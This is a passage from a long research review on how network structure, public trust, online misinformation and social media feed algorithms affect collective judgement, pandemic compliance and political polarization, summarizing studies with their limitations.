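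Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach samples, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Two Australian doctors revived the idea in the 1980s, and bacteria turned out to cause a large share of ulcers.

Dense networks can also weaken people's motive to experiment. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who can either experiment themselves or wait for a neighbour to succeed. People with more neighbours wait more, so a denser network produces less information in total. But it also spreads each discovery further, and people are best off at a moderate density. Something similar could happen with product safety if every hospital assumes that another is running the tests.

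In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts tested the idea that slow networks help groups solve complex problems. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups with fast networks did better, even though the researchers had designed the problem with features that should favour slow ones.

The two studies differed in both the task and the searchers. Mason and Watts's players looked for oil on a map and could use a neighbour's good score to judge roughly where to dig next, while agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation could not use a copied solution to judge where to find a better one. The simulated agents also followed a fixed rule, whereas the players decided for themselves when to copy or explore, and their choices changed with the network and the rewards.

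*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reproduced both results in one set of simulations by changing how the agents learned. Slow networks did better when agents copied whoever was doing best, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, which keeps one early success from taking over. The best network also depends on how much exploration a problem needs, as Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had already found in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*.

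The slow networks also did well on a more realistic task. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes data science contests in which groups with slow networks beat groups with fast ones in every trial, on both their best solution and their average one.

Governing a technology involves both gathering facts and explaining them, and the same network may not suit both tasks. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment in which 16-person groups worked on a complex problem in networks that varied in how tightly they were clustered. Dense clustering led people to find more varied information but propose less varied theories. If that holds outside the laboratory, connectivity will help more with detecting a hazard than with explaining it.

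Groups can avoid much of the trade-off by collaborating before they copy. In simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, groups that first worked on solutions together and only later copied the best one got most of the benefit of both. Public argument online tends to reverse this order, with most people seeing popular answers before they have thought about the question. Legislatures also reverse it if they copy one another's first attempts at laws, as Agre feared.

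### People used to fewer contacts

All these models keep the network fixed. In *Collective Decision-Making Under Changing Social Environments Among Agents Adapted to Sparse Connectivity*, Mann (2021) instead asked what happens when people who have adapted to having few connections suddenly gain many.

In the model, agents choose one after another between options A and B. Each has a private, unreliable hint about which is better and can see some of the earlier choices. An agent with few contacts can treat each contact's choice as separate evidence, because the contacts have probably not seen one another's choices. The agent's best rule is to subtract the number of contacts who chose B from the number who chose A, and weigh the difference against the private hint.

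Mann then connected the agents more densely but left their rule unchanged. The extra evidence helped at first, but past a certain point the agents did worse. Most of the choices they observed were copies of one another, yet they still counted each as new evidence, so a few early choices could decide the whole group's outcome. The best number of contacts grew only with the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times larger did best with about ten times as many contacts.

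This is a plausible account of how sensible people could go wrong online. Someone who hears the same warning from ten neighbours in ten villages has good reason to believe it, but ten posts online may all come from one source, and feed algorithms can make the repetition worse. The model can't show whether this has happened, because it uses groups of 50 to 200 agents who never change their habits, while people do learn, if slowly, to distrust viral posts. Mann recommends teaching people how to respond to social information in a highly connected world.

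### Unknown risks and conflicting interests

The most ambitious use of this research is in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Yang and Sandberg propose that societies improve collective intelligence, meaning a group's ability to process scattered information, as a general protection against catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps with both gusts of wind and stumbles. Preparing for each danger separately would leave a society exposed to dangers nobody has foreseen.

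The best evidence for the judgement of connected groups comes from tasks with a clear score. In one contest, teams had to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them within nine hours by using social media and rewarding people for recruiting good searchers as well as for searching. Forecasting tournaments track each participant's record and give more weight to participants with better records. Their combined forecasts have beaten individual experts on short- and medium-term questions.

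Public argument over a new technology lacks the features that made these groups succeed. A balloon is either there or not, and a forecaster learns within months who was right. Whether a chemical harms people after twenty years also has a correct answer, but nobody can use it yet to judge today's claims. A larger crowd cannot settle a question that the available evidence leaves open. Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that most studies concern routine tasks and that the findings still need testing in urgent, high-stakes situations. They also note that online networks give a few people overwhelming influence, whereas good collective judgement needs influence to be spread fairly evenly.

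Part of the argument is about values, and the jury theorem may not apply to that part at all. It applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the group decides. How many people a reactor will harm has such an answer, but whether that is too many may not, and people who disagree about it are not necessarily making errors that averaging would cancel out.

Conflicting interests can help or harm a group's judgement. Yang and Sandberg see conflicting goals as a resource if a society finds the right way to combine them. Their example is a school of fish, in which each fish prefers its own direction but the school responds to more of its surroundings than any one fish can sense. Unlike a fish, whose swimming shows what it has sensed, a manufacturer can hide what it knows about its product. It can also pay for a campaign that gets thousands of people to repeat the same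 talking points, deliberately making their errors more correlated. Self-interest may also do damage without such a deliberate effort, since *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links self-serving incentives to more imitation and worse group decisions.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are the most promising answer to this problem among the methods Yang and Sandberg discuss. Better-informed traders can profit by betting against someone who tries to push a price the wrong way, so in theory manipulation can even make the market more accurate. This works only if the bet pays out soon enough for traders to care, which rules out many harms that develop slowly.

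They also put hope in committed minorities, small groups that are hardly swayed by other people's opinions. The geochemist Clair Patterson, for instance, built a network of people concerned about the spread of lead in the environment. In one set of experiments, a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a social convention. But conventions have no correct answer, so the result applies equally to a minority that is wrong, or to an industry whose members have agreed never to change their minds.

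## Trust and compliance once a warning is public

Judging a danger correctly protects people only if they act on the warning. They have to hear the advice, believe it, and then do something that is often tedious or costly, such as staying at home for two weeks. If 95% of a population hears the advice, 70% of those people believe it, and 80% of the believers act, about 53% of the population complies. A better network that reaches the last 5% raises compliance to 56%. But if it also carries enough contrary claims to cut belief from 70% to 60%, compliance drops to 48%, even though everyone has heard the advice.

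Few people can check a claim about a virus for themselves, so whether they believe it depends heavily on whether they trust the source. Researchers could study how much trust matters during the Covid-19 pandemic, because many governments asked their citizens to do similar things at about the same time.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Some countries tested far more than others, so the researchers used modelled estimates rather than official case counts. The models combined reported cases, hospital records, deaths and blood surveys that reveal past infections. Estimated infections ranged from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

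They then estimated what each country's infection rate would have been if the country had the world's average seasonal pattern, altitude, income, population density and likely past exposure to related viruses. They adjusted deaths per infection mainly for age, but also for body weight, smoking, air pollution and other conditions. Finally, they tested 28 features of countries, one at a time, against the adjusted rates.

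Pandemic preparedness scores, which rate things like a country's laboratories and its ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, had no meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low and still kept their adjusted infection rates low. Trust was a much better predictor. The share of people who told pollsters that "most people can be trusted" accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, compared with 7.4% for trust in government and 4.2% for national income.

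Bollyky and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the associations are causal, that level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%), and that level of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Trust in other people plausibly matters because isolating seems more worthwhile to someone who expects the neighbours to do it too.

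But it is far from certain that trust itself reduced infections. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and testing one feature at a time can't separate their effects. Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, so a government that controlled the virus well may have earned trust by doing so. Country averages also can't show whether the trusting people were the ones who avoided infection.

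It also isn't clear how trust would have reduced infections. In richer countries, higher trust was associated with higher vaccination, but the link between trust and infections had already appeared by October 2020, before the vaccines. In phone data, larger drops in movement were associated with low corruption but not with trust, so staying at home may not explain the link either. Trusting people may have worn masks more or isolated more readily when ill, which phone data would mostly not show.

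Surveys of individuals fill part of the gap. Bollyky and colleagues cite research from Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines. Researchers in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland found something similar during the 2009 influenza pandemic. These findings are also correlations. They make it likely that trust helps, but the 40% figure is still far too uncertain to use for planning.

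### What mobile internet did to confidence in government

The causal evidence is better on whether the internet changes trust. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for easy browsing and video. They matched coverage maps with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared how attitudes changed in regions that gained coverage early and in regions that gained it late.

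Over the decade, 3G reached an additional 39% of the population in the average region. That lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. It raised the share who thought government corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%.

Phone companies might have built 3G networks first in places where discontent was growing for other reasons, so the researchers looked for signs of this. Confidence did not start to fall before 3G arrived. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, caused no fall. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online.

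The study also used lightning to check whether 3G caused the fall in confidence in government. Strikes damage network equipment and raise its cost, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent lightning, especially in poor countries. There is no obvious reason why lightning would change people's opinion of their government over a decade, so it works rather like a random delay in getting connected. This method confirmed the fall in confidence. In poorer countries, the estimated effect was about 2.5 times as large as in the ordinary comparison, perhaps because the regions affected by lightning had little independent news before 3G arrived.

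A fall in trust can be a correct response to new information. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her government is corrupt. Once she is online, she has an 80% chance of reading about a scandal if the government is corrupt and a 20% chance if it is honest. If she reads about one, she should raise her estimate to 80%, and otherwise lower it to 20%.

Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised approval of the government in the eight least corrupt countries, a group that includes Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom. The gain disappeared when they widened the group to include the United States, which was fourteenth on the same ranking. Actual corruption also became more visible with 3G. In regions with full coverage, the share of people who thought the government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points when the country's recorded corruption rose by a typical amount. In regions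 without 3G, it fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Still, if people's expectations had been sensible, good and bad surprises should have cancelled out and left average trust unchanged. It fell, so either people had thought too well of their governments before, or online news makes governments look worse than they are and readers fail to allow for it. The first explanation fits the finding that 3G reduced approval most where the state controlled newspapers and television but not the internet. The researchers had no data to test the second. Elections in Europe suggest that exposed corruption doesn't fully explain the fall, because voters who left governing parties went to populists. Other opposition parties gained nothing, though they could have campaigned on the same scandals.

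Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought people online just as it did elsewhere, but confidence in government did not change. Censorship can therefore protect trust, and possibly some compliance. But it also leaves citizens unable to tell a good government from a bad one, and the same controls can hold back a warning, as they did with the coronavirus genome in January 2020. Under a corrupt government, an uncensored internet may lead citizens to ignore official health advice even when it is right.

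Multiplying the 3G result by the one from 177 countries would not give a sound estimate of how many infections the internet caused. Guriev and colleagues measured 3G's effect on confidence in government, but not on people's trust in one another, which was the stronger predictor of infections.

### False stories and misleading ones

Individual claims online can also weaken compliance without changing anyone's general view of the government. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, tested this in September 2020, before any Western country had approved a vaccine. They randomly assigned about 4,000 adults in Britain and 4,000 in the United States to see either recent vaccine misinformation or factual posts. Compared with the factual posts, the misinformation reduced the share who would "definitely" accept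 a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

Participants read the material the researchers gave them and answered immediately afterwards. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, granted in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the test could not reproduce a real social media platform. Later experiments had a different result. For *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022), de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed a single invented story to unvaccinated people in six mainly English-speaking countries in June 2021. In the pooled results of this experiment and another, with 2,683 participants in all, false stories slightly raised the intention to get vaccinated, whether the stories favoured or opposed vaccines. By then people had spent months making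 up their minds, and a single story is very little exposure.

Misinformation has large effects on what people believe but small average effects on what they intend to do, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). Few researchers have measured actual behaviour, but a study in Italy found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood vaccination.

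A story that has a small effect on each reader can still do great harm if enough people read it. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this idea to vaccine content on Facebook. They measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, in experiments with 18,725 participants (Allen, 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*). Headlines that suggested a danger to health lowered those intentions most reliably, whether or not they were true (Walsh, *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*). The team then trained a program on these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each link by how many times American users had seen it.

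| | Stories that fact-checkers flagged as false | Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Change in intention to vaccinate, averaged over all US users | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The figures are from CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report by the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. A rough calculation shows where the first column comes from. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views is one view for every 27 users. A false claim lowered a reader's intention by about 1.5 points, and dividing that by 27 gives about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate. The unflagged stories were less persuasive, but their total effect was 46 times as large because many more people saw them.

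More than 50 million people saw one Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination and whose death the authorities were investigating. It had over six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined. The headline could be entirely accurate and still suggest that the vaccination caused the death, which nobody had established.

According to Walsh, Allen estimated that about three million more people could have been vaccinated had they not seen the unflagged stories. A 2.28-point fall in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is equivalent to 5.3 million people, so the estimate holds only if somewhat more than half of that fall became missed vaccinations. The estimate is also based on people's responses to headlines in a survey, and it leaves out photos, videos and posts without links.

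Flagged stories may have had few views partly because Facebook removed them or pushed them down the feed. If so, the ratio of 46 understates how useful fact-checking was. But *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) reports that Facebook removed some antivaccine posts, along with some provaccine ones, and that total engagement with antivaccine content did not fall. The evidence on actual vaccinations is only correlational. *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal* finds that uptake was lower in the parts of the United States with more online misinformation, even after adjusting for politics and income.

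The Tribune story poses a problem for anyone who wants societies to notice hazards early, because public reports of deaths after vaccination are one way real side effects come to light. In April 2021, American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million doses, and the link turned out to be real. An editor can't know in advance whether the vaccine caused a reported death, but can print the number of doses next to the number of deaths, preferably in the headline, since most people on social media read only the headline.

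### Masks and airborne spread

In early 2020, unlike in the earlier examples, the official advice was sometimes wrong and the online doubts right. In late February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. Many readers noticed that these two reasons were hard to reconcile. In March a Czech video campaign urged people to sew their own masks, and the Czech government soon made face coverings compulsory. That same month, writers such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the case for masks to Americans. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its advice on 3 April, and WHO did so on 5 June.

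The dispute about airborne spread lasted longer. On 28 March 2020 WHO announced on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus travelled mainly in droplets, which soon fall to the ground, so it stressed distance and clean hands. Aerosol specialists replied that much smaller particles can stay in the air of a closed room. They pointed to a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, after which 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable Covid-19. In July Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. Within days WHO accepted that the virus could spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it did not plainly describe this as a normal route of infection until 2021.

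The specialists who said Covid-19 spread through the air were right, and people who followed them online could have started opening windows months before officials advised it. The case for masks was stronger than the authorities first acknowledged, though weaker than some campaigners believed. In a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of people, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Surgical masks clearly helped, but the result for cloth masks was uncertain.

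The same networks also carried the claims for ivermectin, so these episodes don't show that dissenters should generally be believed. The aerosol scientists had set out a mechanism and evidence that other specialists could examine, and those specialists increasingly agreed with them. Most of the public had no practical way to follow that argument and still had to decide whom to trust.

### Vaccine confidence since the pandemic

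In the United States, doubts about vaccines have outlasted the emergency. The share of children starting kindergarten with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, below the roughly 95% needed to prevent outbreaks. The country recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. An outbreak in West Texas that year infected 762 people, and by the end of January 2026 one in South Carolina had infected more.

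The internet is an obvious possible cause, but the official source of vaccine information has also changed. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In November the CDC revised a web page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, although large studies in several countries had found no link. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that false claims do more damage when they come from a trusted source than from a fringe one. Fact-checkers' labels on Facebook posts can do little about claims on a government website.

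Polls by the health research organisation KFF found that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to about half by late 2025. Some of the people who stopped trusting the agency distrust vaccines, but others stopped because they had read the evidence on vaccines and autism and saw that the agency was now contradicting it.

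## Social media feeds and political polarization

Two people who distrust the same agency for opposite reasons will struggle to agree on how to fix it, especially if they also dislike each other's politics. In the United States, that dislike has roughly doubled since the late 1970s, by one common measure. Many critics blame social media, particularly its feed algorithms. Since 2020, researchers have tested this claim by changing the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers.

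### How a feed could polarize its users

Early social media feeds showed the newest posts from the accounts a user followed. A feed algorithm instead gathers candidate posts, which on some platforms include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, like it, reply to it or keep watching it. It combines these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

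Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, counting one point for a like and ten for a reply. For a certain user, a photo of a new park has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A post mocking the other party has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The platform shows the mocking post first, even though the user is less likely to like it.

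*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that could follow, in which users click on posts that match their politics, the algorithm ranks similar posts higher, and the users end up hearing mostly from their own side. The tone of the posts may matter too. Earlier research cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that insults, moral outrage and hostility towards the other side attract more engagement. A feed that ranks posts by engagement would then show more of this content, and anyone who wants an audience would have a reason to write it.

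The evidence for these mechanisms is mixed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what all active American adults saw on Facebook in summer 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the other side. But only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, and political content made up just 6.9% of the median user's feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X, formerly Twitter, drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

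### Dislike, disagreement and standard deviations

Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side, whereas ideological polarization is disagreement about policy. People can disagree fiercely about nuclear power, for example, and stay on good terms. TU Dresden's *Political Polarization in Germany 2025* (2026), based on a survey of about 34,000 people in eight European Union countries, stresses that not all disagreement threatens social cohesion.

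Ideological polarization grows when the parties move apart and also when the members of each party become more alike, as Mehlhaff explains in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*. If conservative Democrats become Republicans and liberal Republicans become Democrats, the parties polarize even though nobody has changed their mind about any policy. If everyone moves the same distance to the right, opinion has shifted but the parties are no further apart.

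Surveys usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 points. For countries with several parties, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* gives larger parties more weight. For example, a voter might give 80 to their own party, 50 to a large rival and 20 to a rival one-third that size. The gaps are 30 and 60 points, and the first counts three times as much as the second, so the weighted average is 37.5 points.

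Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. When a trait follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The average American gap was 27.4 points in 1978, with a standard deviation of 26.7, and rose to 56.3 points by 2020. That increase of 28.9 points is 1.08 standard deviations (28.9 / 26.7).

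On a bell curve, an increase that large would move someone from the middle of the 1978 population past about 86% of it. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move the same person past about 55%, and an effect of 0.03 past about 51%. Most of the effects in the feed experiments are between zero and 0.12 standard deviations.

### What 496 articles found

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics published up to September 2021. Only 24 gave causal evidence. Both the correlational and the causal articles generally linked digital media to more political participation, from liking a message to protesting under an oppressive regime. Most also linked it to more political knowledge, though less consistently. But they also linked it to lower trust in institutions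 and greater polarization.

Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harms appeared mainly in Europe and the United States. The lack of research on authoritarian states may explain part of this contrast. The meaning of a result can also depend on the country, since a loss of trust that weakens a democracy may be a first step towards replacing a dictatorship. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only in places where nationalist feeling was already present, as Agre's idea of amplification would predict.

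The review's favorable findings may be overstated. On measures such as participation, knowledge and trust, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while those that did reported 19 and 14. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found few studies showing no effect, and suspected that researchers had left some of these unpublished. They asked for such work through large mailing lists but received nothing that met their criteria.

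Some of the causal studies of polarization had conflicting results. In one experiment, Twitter users who saw opposing views became more polarized. In another, Facebook users who saw news from outlets on the other side came to dislike that side slightly less. The review also counts everything from broadband access to a single platform as digital media, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from feed algorithms. Researchers had to change the feeds themselves to measure that.

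### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users for three months around the American presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication of any result.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, but political posts rose by 15% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Affective polarization, disagreement on issues and political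 knowledge did not change significantly. A separate test removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which took away more than half of the political news. Participants then knew less about the news, but their polarization did not measurably change.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the loop more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. They moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, which cut those posts' share of what users saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Users also clicked on, liked or shared a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw. None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

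Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues criticized the timing of the Meta studies in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed algorithm in 2020 to limit false claims of election fraud, and they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. For at least part of their experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. This matters much less for their results on attitudes than for their finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content.

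Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, also criticized the timing in an interview. She argued that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by that autumn, and that posts from those groups would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* similarly argues that Facebook collects far more posts than anyone could read because it expects to rank them, so showing them all chronologically is a poor substitute for a feed designed without ranking.

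### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of the feed instead of its sources. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, ran on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The model marked a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs, and about one post in ten did.

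After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed users' feeds for a week. For some users it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting the number they saw by 91%. For others it added hostile posts that suited their own politics. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The margins of error were wide, and the warming could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

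Adding about 11 hostile posts a day cooled feelings roughly as much as removing 85 warmed them. The groups were too small to compare the two changes precisely, but the pattern fits a warning from Nyhan and colleagues that increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than cutting it would calm them. For ethical reasons, their study cut such content rather than increasing it.

Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed. The emotions seem to have faded quickly, since a survey after the experiment found no significant difference. The change in feelings towards the other party may have faded eventually too, but ten days was too short to find out.

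### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some people had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off, so the researchers could test each change separately.

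About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and current affairs. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off did not change political views, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

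The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations, and it led some of them to follow conservative activists. Because users still follow these accounts after turning the algorithm off, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

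This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose it may react differently to political posts. The results also come from one platform in one year. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea. The study used paid quizzes to get young Americans to follow progressive online creators for five months, and their policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations. So the accounts people follow can change their opinions in either direction.

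### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension either reranked each user's feed in one of five ways or left it unchanged. Some rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Another added posts from reliable news outlets, and others favoured political posts likely to surprise or interest both parties.

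Averaged across the five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 points, as people warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own. These figures don't convert directly into each other, because the index also included a question about being friends with the other side's supporters. The two rankings with the largest effects, one that added news and one that combined constructive posts with less outrage, each reduced the index by about 0.04 standard deviations.

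The gains were limited. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, and users reported slightly worse experiences overall. Many people dropped out. The researchers received 16,823 responses to the first survey but only 3,739 to the last, though they found no sign that people left one group more than another. Active time fell by less than half a minute a day on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, so a platform could make its feed calmer without losing much business.

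| Experiment | Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Views on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 3 months | Algorithm off (Facebook and Instagram) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 3 months | A third fewer like-minded posts (Facebook) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts (X) | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | Not reported |
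| Gauthier and colleagues, 7 weeks | Algorithm on (X) | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 7 weeks | Algorithm off (X) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues, 6 months | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit and X) | Gap 1.5 points smaller | Not reported |

### How the results fit together

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Switching an algorithm off did not change policy views on Facebook, Instagram or X, and only Gauthier and colleagues tested switching one on. The Meta studies therefore provide little evidence about how the algorithms had affected people in earlier years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no difference between newer and older Facebook users.

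Affective polarization did not change even when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, so lasting changes in whom people follow can't explain the results for that measure. The size of the effects explains part of the pattern. A change of 0.03 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out for their eight measures as a group. But their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02 in affective polarization, so they had a fair chance of detecting an effect like the one Stray and colleagues found.

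More likely, the results depended on what each experiment removed. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook only reduced uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. A chronological feed cut incivility much more, but it also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, which may have cancelled the benefit. People's feelings changed when researchers targeted hostile posts or added better ones. If this is right, insults matter more than how many like-minded posts a user sees, and a feed can contain plenty of like-minded posts without making the user hate anyone.

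Even the successful changes had small effects compared with the problem. A reduction of 1.5 points is about 5% of the growth in the American gap since 1978. Stray and colleagues describe the same reduction as undoing two and a half years of average growth.

A shift in policy views can also divide people without making them dislike each other more. In the X experiment, Republicans and independents seem to have moved to the right, while Democrats hardly moved. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference, but such a shift would widen the disagreement between the parties.

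### What experiments on individuals leave out

Each of these studies changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a country of more than 300 million people. If social media had made every politician angrier, participants with altered feeds and the control group would have heard the same angry speeches, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed this effect.

Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect because people influence one another. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized users then liked and shared less polarizing posts. If each one-point fall in a person's hostility lowered the hostility of the people around them by half a point, an initial fall of 1.5 points would lead to a further 0.75, then 0.375, and so on, for a total of 3 points. If the knock-on effect were 0.9 points instead of half a point, the total would be 15 points. Nobody has measured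 the actual size of the knock-on effect.

Politicians and journalists might respond even more strongly than ordinary users to what feeds reward. A legislator who learns that insults reach ten times as many people as explanations has a reason to post insults, and television then repeats them to viewers who have never used the app. If every platform rewarded constructive posts, some politicians and journalists would probably change their style. Others might move their insults to cable news or e-mail lists, so the national effect could also be smaller than optimists hope.

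### Twelve countries, one internet

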